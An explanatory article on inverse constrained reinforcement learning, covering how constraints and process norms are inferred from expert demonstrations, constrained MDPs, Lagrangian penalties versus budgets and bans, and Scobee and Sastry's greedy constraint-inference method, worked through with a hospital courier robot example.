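# Learning Constraints and Process Norms from Demonstrations: Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning

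## What does it mean to learn a constraint instead of a reward?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of an expert at work to infer which situations or actions the expert treats as off limits. It usually assumes the expert's goal is known. For example, a programmer may know that a taxi driver wants to reach the airport quickly, and use ICRL to find out which manoeuvres the driver avoids even when they would save time. The result is a constraint, a rule that excludes some behaviour, which engineers can build into a robot or another program with its own task.

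The field grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts: a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number for each step. An agent is anything that acts, including a person. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is an expert's recorded trajectory. J(π, r) is the average total reward r that policy π collects. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so they count less than early ones.

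Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward that would explain them. It appeals to engineers because experts can often do a task that nobody can specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver should trade off different considerations. IRL looks for a reward r such that J(expert, r) ≥ J(π, r) for every policy π, where J is the expected return. Far too many rewards meet this condition. For example, if r is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and every policy is optimal. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most trivial case of a general difficulty, which is that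 infinitely many rewards can make the same policy optimal. Much of the IRL literature consists of extra assumptions for choosing among them.

### The hospital courier

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry samples from a ward to the laboratory. It can cross a patient's room, which takes 4 steps, follow the corridor, which takes 6, or go through the basement, which takes 9. The reward is minus the number of steps, so the three routes earn −4, −6 and −9. The robot's designers first record the hospital's human couriers making the same trip, and every courier takes the corridor every time. What should the designers' program conclude from these recordings?

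An IRL program would look for a reward that ranks the corridor first, and many rewards would do this. An extra penalty of 3 for entering the room changes the totals to −7, −6 and −9. A penalty of 50 or a bonus of 3 for using the corridor would also work. An ICRL program keeps the reward at minus one per step and looks for a prohibition that would make the corridor the best permitted route, such as a ban on entering the patient's room.

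That answer rests on an inference used throughout the field: if the expert could have taken a higher-reward path and did not, that path was probably off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) frames this inference in terms of cost. Each safe and optimal demonstration implies a set of lower-cost trajectories, all of which must violate some unknown constraint. The set includes only trajectories that the robot could physically carry out and that share the demonstration's start and goal, since a lower-cost path that the robot could not follow is no evidence of a constraint.

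No courier used the basement either, but its absence from the recordings is uninformative, because a courier in a hurry would skip a 9-step route whether or not the hospital allowed it. A program that closed every place the couriers never visited would close the basement too, and the robot would have nowhere to go on a day when cleaners block the corridor. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that earlier methods often made this mistake, forbidding everything the expert had not done.

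One standard remedy is to add a prohibition only when the recordings require it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as alternating between planning and comparing the plan with the recordings. In the courier's case, the program first plans with no prohibitions and gets the route through the room. No courier went that way, so it marks the room as forbidden. It plans again, gets the corridor, finds that this matches the recordings, and stops without ever considering the basement. On a larger map, many different prohibitions could explain the same trips, and Scobee and Sastry choose the ones that make the recorded trips most probable.

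All of this depends on the couriers choosing efficient routes. Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect experts with a tolerance, δ. In this example, a demonstration may take up to (1 + δ) times as many steps as the shortest permitted route, so a 6-step demonstration implies that no permitted route is shorter than 6/(1 + δ) steps. If δ is 0.2, the bound is 5 steps, and the 4-step route through the room must be forbidden. If δ is 0.5, the bound falls to 4, and the room may be a permitted shortcut that the couriers overlooked. The designers also have to be right that couriers care only about the number of steps, because couriers who disliked sickrooms, or whose trolley was too wide for the door, would produce the same recordings as couriers forbidden to enter.

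The literature uses "constraint" for physical limits and hazards as well as rules. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For one particular car on one particular road, a speed limit may prohibit anything above 100 km/h, and the engine may be incapable of more than 4 m/s². Both count as constraints, although only the speed limit is a norm. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) draw a cartoon in which a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges. The simulator that trains the robot contains no lion, but the expert's detour still shows that the short bridge is to be avoided, "for some unknown reason". An engineer who only wants the robot to survive doesn't need to know the reason, but it matters to someone who wants to learn what a community considers acceptable.

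### Process and outcome

The courier robot delivers the samples to the laboratory whichever route it takes, but the shortcut is objectionable because it goes past a patient's bed. The standard behind this objection is a process norm, which concerns how someone achieves a result rather than which result they achieve.

Everyday life is full of constraints on how people reach their goals. A man who needs a ladder to clean his gutters can ask his neighbour for it, or he can take it without asking while the neighbour is at work. Either way, the gutters are clean and the ladder is back in its place by evening, but most people would accept only the first. Similarly, a driver who uses the pavement to get to work reaches the same office as one who stays on the road, but breaks the rules on the way. Anwar and colleagues point out that a person trying to minimise travel time will still take care not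 to break traffic rules or endanger passers-by, and that human drivers share this understanding without spelling it out.

Mathematically, rewards and constraints can each apply to both process and outcomes. An MDP gives a reward at every step, so a designer could write a reward that penalizes taking a ladder without asking. A constraint can also protect an outcome, such as unbroken plates in Kim and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot that must not break them. Anwar and colleagues instead separate rewards from constraints by what is easy to write down. They argue that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task itself is often simple to encode, so the designer writes that part, and their method learns the "other things" from demonstrations. Those other things will include many process norms, along with hazards and physical limits.

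### Why designers wanted constraints

People leave things out when they give instructions. Kim and colleagues observe that if you asked a friend to make toast in your kitchen, you would be surprised if they broke some of your plates, yet you would never think to mention the plates. A human helper understands this without being told, but somebody has to state the condition for a robot, and it is hard to formalise and easy to forget. Chou and colleagues add that for a robot with many jobs, programming every constraint by hand is impractical even for a user who remembers them all.

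Constraints may also carry over from one job to the next. The plates matter whether the robot is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the hospital, the rule about the patient's room should hold when the robot carries laundry, a job with a different destination and reward. Anwar and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020. They barred a simulated four-legged robot called Ant from a region behind its starting area and learned the constraint from demonstrations. They then applied the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. For the point-shaped robot, they had to relearn the constraint from position alone, since Ant's other measurements describe its own body. Both new robots reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they blocked so much else that the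 robots got less reward than one trained without constraints.

That is encouraging, but the barred region was simple and the experimenters had chosen it themselves. Later work has not settled how accurately such methods recover constraints in general. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still list the scarcity of theoretical guarantees as a weakness of ICRL. They also object that most ICRL methods need trial and error, during which a robot may break the rule it is supposed to learn.

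Another reason to learn constraints is that a single reward that reproduces everything an expert does may have to be very complicated, whereas a simple reward with a few prohibitions can explain the same behaviour and is easier to read. Scobee and Sastry made this case in 2019, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) repeats it. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) noted in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for robots that handle objects, the rewards IRL recovers often do not explicitly capture implicit requirements, such as keeping two parts aligned or limiting the force on them.

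### A short history, and the names

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which performance measures would make a given control law optimal, and found the answer for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended the question to MDPs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, again treating the objective as the unknown. They were concerned that a large set of rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy, and proposed choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

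Roboticists came to constraints separately, because they wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach a robot by showing it a task. *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments* (Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues, 2007) dealt with the order of steps. Someone has to open the fridge before taking anything out of it, but can put either the plate or the fork on the table first. A program can't tell from a single demonstration which orderings are necessary and which are habit, so theirs began by treating the whole order of the first demonstration as compulsory, then dropped any ordering that a later demonstration reversed. After four demonstrations with a plate, a fork and a cup, it had correctly dropped every ordering. *C-LEARN* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2017) taught robots geometric constraints, such as that two axes must stay parallel,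 by varying the position of the objects between demonstrations and looking for what stayed the same.

Both of these systems treat regularity as the sign of a constraint. In the hospital recordings, every courier used the corridor, so that principle would make the corridor compulsory. In 2018, Chou and colleagues instead inferred constraints from the more efficient options that the expert had passed up, which is why knowing the expert's goal became so important. Their method could identify a set of possible constraints but had no principled way to rank them. In a 2020 machine-learning conference paper, Scobee and Sastry showed how to rank them for problems with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network, which made continuous motion manageable, and named the field ICRL. Later papers usually cite their work as Malik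 et al. (2021), after its conference version. By January 2025, when *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey by Liu and colleagues, there were enough methods to sort by setting: random environments, scarce data, unknown rewards, and multiple agents. Researchers are still removing the original assumptions. For example, the 2026 work on multi-objective inference allows experts to have different goals, and learns each group's reward along with the constraints that all the groups share.

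Researchers have never settled on one name for this problem. Chou and colleagues called it the "inverse constraint learning problem", and Kim and colleagues call the field inverse constraint learning, or ICL. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also uses ICL, and defines it as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward, which is the same task as ICRL. "Constraint inference" usually means the same thing. Control engineers use the term constrained inverse optimal control. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods use the equations that any constrained optimum must satisfy. This lets them learn from little data, but they typically require a known model of how the system moves and a constraint of known form. Constrained inverse reinforcement learning is easily confused with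 ICRL because the names differ only in word order, but in that problem the researcher supplies the constraints and the program infers the reward.

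## How can a norm be written as a constrained decision problem?

A planning program can follow a rule such as "don't cut through the patient's room" once someone has written the rule as a cost and a limit. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an MDP with one or more cost functions. A cost c(s, a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s, just as a reward is. The expected total reward of a policy π is

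J(π, r) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over the time steps t. J(π, c) is the same sum with the cost in place of the reward. The CMDP problem is then to

maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε.

The limit is ε, and a problem with several norms has one such inequality for each norm. In the hospital, the cost is 1 for entering the patient's room and 0 for everything else. If every trip counts equally and there is no discounting, J(π, c) is the share of trips that go through the room.

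The value of ε determines how strict the norm is. When costs are never negative, ε = 0 gives a hard constraint, which rules out any policy that has any chance of incurring a cost. A positive ε gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint permits visits to states whose cost is far above ε, as long as those visits are rare enough.

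### Which norms take which form

| Form | Condition | Everyday norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a state, an action or a feature | J(π, c) = 0 | Stay out of the operating theatre; don't overtake on a bend; never exceed 100 km/h |
| Budget | J(π, c) ≤ ε | No more than two noisy night deliveries a month, on average |
| Duty | J(π, b) ≥ k, where b counts good deeds | Spend at least a third of the shift on each ward |
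| Limit on the chance of any breach | P(at least one violation) ≤ δ | Don't let the secret out |
| Constraint on whole trajectories | E[c(τ)] ≤ ε, where τ is the full sequence of states and actions | Knock before you enter |

A feature is a property that many states share, such as a speed above 100 km/h, so banning one feature can cover a whole road. A duty is a budget with the sign reversed, since requiring a quantity to be at least k is the same as requiring its negative to be at most −k.

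A budget limits the average number of violations, which is different from limiting the chance of any violation. Suppose two robots each make ten trips per shift. One crosses the patient's room twice in every shift. The other crosses on all ten trips of one shift in five, and otherwise never. Both use the same budget, an average of two crossings per shift, but the first robot breaks the rule in every shift and the second in only 20% of them. Limiting the chance of any violation makes sense when the first one causes most of the harm, as with a secret or a sterile room. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints of this kind, which require the agent to stay within a safe set of states for the whole run with high probability. They are harder to optimise because common learning methods require the rate at which this probability changes with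 the policy, and there is no ready formula for that rate. A cautious designer can limit the expected number of violations instead, which also limits the chance of any violation because that chance is never larger than the expected number.

A cost on single steps doesn't capture the norm of knocking before entering, because the same step through the door is fine after a knock and rude without one. Liu and colleagues describe constraints on trajectories as more expressive because the cost of a whole trajectory need not be the sum of the costs of its steps. To use such a constraint, the program has to keep track of what has already happened.

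### Why the problem becomes a linear program

It is awkward to search over policies directly. Changing what the robot does early in a trip also changes how often it reaches later states, and these effects multiply. The algebra is simpler if the program searches over occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy is in each state and takes each action:

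ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. Total reward satisfies (1 − γ) J(π, r) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), and the same holds for cost, so both the goal and the norm are linear in ρ.

Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because a robot can't be in a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. For every state s, the entries must satisfy

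Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over every state s′ and action a′ that could lead to s. This condition is linear too. Maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The program then recovers the policy by division: the probability of action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

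Geometrically, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear goal reaches its maximum at some corner, so an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the cut, which are usually mixtures of deterministic policies. If at least one policy satisfies all n constraints, then some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay that draws on Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs.

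### A courier with a 20% allowance

Suppose the hospital lets the robot cross the patient's room on at most 20% of trips. As before, the room route takes 4 steps and the corridor 6, and the longer basement route can be left out. If p is the share of trips through the room, the average trip takes

4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p steps.

This falls as p rises, so the best permitted policy crosses the room as often as the limit allows. It crosses the room on 20% of trips, takes the corridor on the other 80%, and averages 5.6 steps. No deterministic policy within the limit does as well, because always taking the corridor averages 6 steps and always crossing the room exceeds the limit.

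The Lagrangian is a way of moving the limit into the goal. It charges a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above ε:

L(π, λ) = J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − ε).

For the courier this becomes

L = −(6 − 2p) − λ(p − 0.2) = −6 + (2 − λ)p + 0.2λ.

Each crossing saves 2 steps but incurs a penalty of λ. The robot therefore always crosses (p = 1) if λ is below 2 and never crosses (p = 0) if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, p drops out of the formula, so every mixture has the same score, −5.6.

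To find the right price, the program works out the best achievable value of L for each λ. This is the dual function, which here is

d(λ) = −6 + 0.2λ + max(0, 2 − λ).

It equals −4 at λ = 0, −4.8 at λ = 1, −5.6 at λ = 2 and −5.4 at λ = 3. Its lowest value, −5.6 at λ = 2, matches the score of the best permitted policy. The multiplier also measures how much a slightly looser norm would shorten trips. Raising the allowance from 20% to 21% would save 0.02 steps per trip.

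Now suppose the robot moves to a hospital with no basement route and a 12-step corridor. The same allowance gives an average of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.4 steps. Each crossing now saves 8 steps, so the multiplier is 8. With the old penalty of 2, the robot would cross the room on every trip, since 4 + 2 is less than 12. With a penalty of 8 in the first hospital, it would never cross, leaving the allowance unused. The constraint, "at most 20% of trips", needs no adjustment in either building. A fixed penalty can therefore replace a constraint in one environment but not across environments. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem formally for learned penalties.

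### Do constraints go beyond reward maximisation?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Constraints are an obvious test of it because a CMDP has more than one objective.

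Szepesvári argues that CMDPs are different from MDPs. Even if the right multiplier is known, adding the cost to the reward, weighted by that multiplier, and solving the resulting MDP may not solve the CMDP. He calls the assumption that it will the scalarization fallacy. With the courier's multiplier set to 2, the 20% mixture is optimal, but so is crossing the room every time, and a program that looks for any optimal policy may return that one. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but only the equal mixture is safe if the opponent can adapt. Similarly, the right policy for a CMDP is one that would still hold up if the multiplier could change in response.

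An earlier theorem seems to imply the opposite. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the lowest value of the dual function equals the value of the best permitted policy, as it did for the courier. They concluded that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, and that varying the weights traces the same trade-offs as varying the limits. Their proof assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly within every limit. The courier example meets this condition because always taking the corridor has a cost of 0, below the limit of 0.2.

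The two claims are compatible, because the theorem is about values and Szepesvári's objection is about policies. The four researchers who proved the theorem later published an example of the difference in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing evenly between its two available moves at every step. They argue that no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure this behaviour. A short calculation shows why. If both regions are worth less than the middle, the best policies spend half their time in the middle, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region is worth more than the middle and at least as much as the other region, staying there forever is optimal.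 If all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the reward doesn't favour the right one.

Their solution adjusts the weights while the agent acts. When the agent falls behind in one region, the weight on that region rises until the agent goes back. They proved that the resulting behaviour meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, although it never settles into one fixed policy. The agent has to treat the current weights as part of its state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar result for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. No reward that depends only on the state and action can express these problems in general, but they can be solved as a game in which the reward changes in response to the policy. Soft constraints therefore go beyond maximising a fixed reward over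 the original states and actions. How much this weakens the reward hypothesis depends on whether its defenders may change the reward over time or add to the state.

The 2019 theorem doesn't apply to hard constraints. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can have a cost below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. In a finite MDP, however, a large enough finite penalty still enforces the constraint, provided that some policy satisfies it. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so those that violate the constraint have a smallest expected cost, k, which is above zero. There is also a largest amount, D, by which the reward of any of them exceeds that of the best compliant policy. With a penalty above D/k, they all score lower than that compliant policy. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture can't score higher than the best policy in it. For the courier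 in the first hospital, D is 2 and k is 1, so any penalty above 2 enforces a total ban.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved a related result for deterministic systems that must never enter a failure set, the states in which the constraint has been violated. For any penalty above a certain threshold, every optimal controller is safe and also optimal for the original constrained task. Their proof requires a fixed upper bound on how long the system can take to fail once failure has become unavoidable. Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so the threshold can grow exponentially with that delay.

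They also showed that the threshold can be hard to guess. In a simplified satellite model, they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target altitude, regardless of the satellite's speed. A penalty of 1 for crashing or drifting out of radio range was too small, and the controller became safe everywhere only when the penalty reached 111. The argument for a finite penalty can also fail when actions are continuous. Suppose a driver who exceeds the speed limit by a gains √a in reward and incurs a cost of a. For any penalty λ, the driver does best to exceed the limit by 1/(4λ²), if the car can go that fast. This excess shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so even a hard ban is not always equivalent to a finite penalty.

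### What does a budget mean as a norm?

A budget of 20% lets the robot disturb the patient on one trip in five just to save two steps. That suits nuisances, which people tolerate in moderation, but it is a poor description of most of the norms people teach each other. For example, someone who says you should ask before borrowing a ladder doesn't mean that you may skip asking 20% of the time.

People usually make exceptions for a reason, and a budget can sometimes produce similar behaviour. Suppose that in the first hospital the corridor is congested on one trip in five, and then takes 12 steps instead of 6. With a 20% budget, the robot does best to cross the room on exactly those trips, because each crossing then saves 8 steps instead of 2. It no longer needs to randomise, and any fixed penalty between 2 and 8 gives the same behaviour. This resembles a rule with an exception for emergencies,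 but the robot picks these trips because they save the most steps. It would cross at three in the morning as readily as at noon unless the designers made night-time crossings count for more.

Averages also combine violations that people would want to keep separate. If half of the robot's trips start on a ward where no shortcut exists, it can cross the room on 40% of the others and still meet the 20% limit overall. Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show that the best policy in a CMDP, unlike in an MDP, can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. Whether the robot may enter a particular room on a particular day then depends on what it does elsewhere. If it passes five patients' rooms equally often, it could cross one patient's room every time, and no other, and still meet the limit. The designers can prevent this by giving each patient a separate constraint, but they have to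 anticipate the problem. Discounting also makes later violations count less, so with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start. A hard ban avoids these problems because it allows no chance of a violation, at any time or against any patient.

A randomised policy is hard to defend to the people it affects. Szepesvári notes that a system that chooses at random what a customer sees raises questions of accountability and explanation, and says the same of self-driving cars. Requiring a deterministic policy avoids this, but even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large problems.

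### Imposing norms that are already known

Designers who know the norm can write the constraint themselves, without demonstrations. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein did this for a simulated self-driving car in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), with constraints on the occupancy measure based on three simplified ethical theories. The constraint for divine command theory is a hard ban, under which the car must have zero probability of entering a forbidden state. The constraint for a theory of competing duties is a budget, under which the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay below a tolerance. The constraint for virtue ethics allows only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

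Across three journeys, a ban on speeding made the car's trips 15% to 20% longer than those of a car with no ethical constraints. On the first journey, raising the tolerance for neglected duties from 3 to 9 reduced the increase from 16% to 8%. Imitating exemplars who avoided highways and crowded places made trips 30% to 94% longer. Part of the reason may be that this constraint forbids whatever the exemplars didn't happen to do, the same mistake that would bar the courier robot from the basement.

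Svegliato and colleagues then asked seven planning and robotics experts to enforce the same moral requirements in two ways, by editing the car's reward and by specifying duties with a tolerance. All the policies built from duties were as fast as the requirements allowed, while most of those built by editing rewards either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards. Seven people is a small sample, and the main requirement was a limit of one expected violation, which is awkward to hit by adjusting a penalty. The advantage of duties might be smaller for an outright ban.

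A constraint can also leave no policy that satisfies it. If the patient's room were the only way to the laboratory, a hard ban would make the delivery impossible, while a penalty would still produce a plan. Svegliato and colleagues say that developers in this position should reconsider the moral implications of the system, and adjust the task model or the ethical requirements only if that is safe.

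Norm-guided reinforcement learning uses penalties but is more careful about where it applies them. In Neufeld (2022), *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a theorem prover checks each action against norms written in a logic that can handle exceptions and definitions. The test used a small version of the video game Pac-Man, with a norm requiring the player to be benevolent. Two further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The program received a penalty whenever the prover found a violation. Neufeld relies on an earlier theorem that, if a compliant policy exists, some finite weight on these penalties makes every optimal policy compliant, much as with the hard bans above.

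In these 2022 experiments, an ordinary learner ate 0.85 ghosts per game and the norm-guided learner ate 0.14. The theorem covers only optimal policies, and a program trained on a limited number of games may not reach one. Neufeld also tried a monitor that blocked forbidden moves during play. It stopped the ordinary learner from eating any ghosts but cut its share of games won from 69% to 47%, because that learner had never planned around the rule. With the monitor, the norm-guided learner committed almost no violations and won 86% of its games.

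Neufeld's method has trouble with rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Suppose you should ask before borrowing a ladder, but if you take it without asking, you should leave a note. The method would punish the agent equally with or without the note, so the agent would have no incentive to leave one. A hard constraint has the same weakness because it rules out taking the ladder without asking, with or without a note, and doesn't rank the two actions. A budget can rank them if the designer assigns a higher cost to leaving no note, but it then also permits some borrowing without asking.

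## How is a forbidden set inferred from demonstrations?

Many programs that infer constraints build on Scobee and Sastry's method, which looks for the outright bans that would make the demonstrations most likely. The method starts from a nominal MDP, a model of the task that includes the known reward but none of the unknown bans.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Calculating how probable a recording is requires a model of how experts behave. If the model assumed that couriers always take the shortest permitted route, a single careless detour would have a probability of zero. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to IRL in 2008 and which allows for lapses. When every action has a certain result, the probability of a path ξ is

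P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and β measures how closely the expert follows the reward. Z is a normalising sum, which adds up exp(β R) over every possible path so that the probabilities total one. If β is zero, all paths are equally likely. As β grows, the best path takes nearly all the probability.

With β = 1, each extra step makes a courier's route about 2.7 times less likely. If nothing is forbidden, the courier goes through the room (4 steps) with a probability of about 0.876, the corridor (6 steps) with about 0.118, and the basement (9 steps) with about 0.006.

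### What a ban does to the probabilities

A ban removes every path that breaks it. The remaining paths keep their rewards, but each becomes more probable because Z is now a sum over fewer paths.

| | Nothing forbidden | Room forbidden | Room and basement forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 0.876 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.118 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Basement | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Normalising sum Z | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |

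Suppose the designers have recorded ten trips, all along the corridor. The chance that all ten would take the corridor is about one in two billion if nothing is forbidden, and about 62% if the room is forbidden.

For N recorded paths and a set of bans C, the probability of the recordings is the product of their exp(R) terms divided by Z(C)ᴺ if no path breaks a ban, and zero otherwise. The recordings and the reward are fixed, so a program can raise this probability only by shrinking Z(C). The best bans therefore remove the most probability from the nominal model without removing any path that an expert took. A ban on the room removes 88% of the expected trips, while a ban on the basement alone removes 0.6%.

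The designers want the set of bans that is most probable given the recordings, whereas the method finds the set that makes the recordings most probable. These are the same set if all sets of bans are equally plausible beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry assume. In practice, designers usually know that some bans are more plausible than others. For example, a hospital is more likely to close a patient's room than a basement passage. The method ignores this knowledge unless the designers build it in.

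The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Forbidding the basement as well raises the probability of the recordings to 1, the highest possible value. If a program may forbid any combination of states and actions, it can always maximize this probability by forbidding everything that the recordings don't contain. Scobee and Sastry call this the trivial solution.

Scobee and Sastry consider several ways to avoid inferring too many bans. Designers could restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints. They could also penalise each ban, which Liu and colleagues write as maximising log P(removed paths) − α|C|, where |C| is the number of bans and α is the penalty per ban. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every candidate ban, so a map with 100 candidates has about 10³⁰ of them. Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time and stop early.

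### The greedy algorithm

Each candidate ban covers a single state, action or feature. The program compares the bans by the share of expected trips that would break each one at least once. The usual maximum entropy calculation counts visits instead, so a courier who steps in and out of a doorway three times is counted three times, even though a ban on the doorway would remove only one trip. The modified calculation moves forward one time step at a time, tracks the share of trips that have already encountered each feature, and adds only those that encounter it for the first time. One pass gives the shares for all the candidates, so a ban on a place can be compared directly with a ban on a type of movement.

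The program discards any candidate that would exclude a recorded trip, forbids the remaining candidate that removes the largest share of expected trips, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats. If the bans leave some state with no permitted action, it also forbids any action that is certain to lead there.

This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. Finding the best combination of bans is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, but the greedy answer can't be too far behind. After i bans, it has removed at least

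1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i bans would have removed. That is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and about 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

The bound applies only to how much probability the bans remove, so the bans can still be wrong. Suppose a larger hospital forbids couriers to cross two wards. In the nominal model, 45% of trips cross the first ward, another 45% cross the second, and half of all trips pass through a lobby on the way to one of them. The lobby is open to everyone, but couriers who avoid both wards have no reason to go there. The algorithm bans the lobby first because it accounts for the most trips. It then bans one ward, which brings the total removed to 70% of trips. Banning the two wards instead would have removed 90%. A third ban closes the other ward, but the algorithm never lifts the ban on the lobby.

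### When to stop

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(ξ) is a path's share of the recordings and Q(ξ) is its probability in the model, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ξ) ln(P(ξ)/Q(ξ)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly. When all the recordings show the same path, it equals −ln Q for that path. The ten corridor trips start with a divergence of −ln 0.118, or about 2.13. Forbidding the room cuts this to about 0.05. Forbidding the basement too would bring it to zero, but that reduction of 0.05 is less than the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry required in their experiments, so the algorithm stops without forbidding the basement.

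The test uses the divergence rather than the probability of the recordings because the probability depends on how many recordings there are. Closing the basement makes ten corridor trips 1.6 times more probable and a hundred about 130 times more probable. The divergence is an average per trip, so the gain is 0.05 in both cases.

A ban that removes a share m of the trips expected under the current model reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − m). With a threshold of 0.1 on this reduction, the algorithm ignores any ban that would remove less than about 9.5% of those trips. Once the room is closed, the basement accounts for 4.7% of expected trips, so the algorithm would ignore a ban on it.

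### Tests on a simulated grid

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The simulated agent had to take a short path from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and could move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The true rules forbade some cells, some directions of movement and a feature that certain cells shared. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred six bans, first on the feature, then on a direction, then on individual cells (Scobee, 2020, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doctoral dissertation). All six agreed with the true rules. The test was favourable because the researchers generated the demonstrations from the same maximum entropy model that the algorithm assumes.

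Even so, the algorithm missed some of the rules. One of them forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading right along the bottom of the grid would almost never do. Banning that move removes hardly any expected paths, so the rule never reaches the threshold. The omission is harmless while the task stays the same. But if a robot used the learned rules to travel from the bottom right to the top left, the forbidden move would be the most natural one to make, and the learned rules would allow it.

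The researchers also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten runs for each setting. At lower thresholds, a larger share of the algorithm's bans were false. More demonstrations reduced this share because fewer permitted cells went unvisited by chance. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the recordings closely even when many of its bans were wrong, so a close match is weak evidence that the bans are right.

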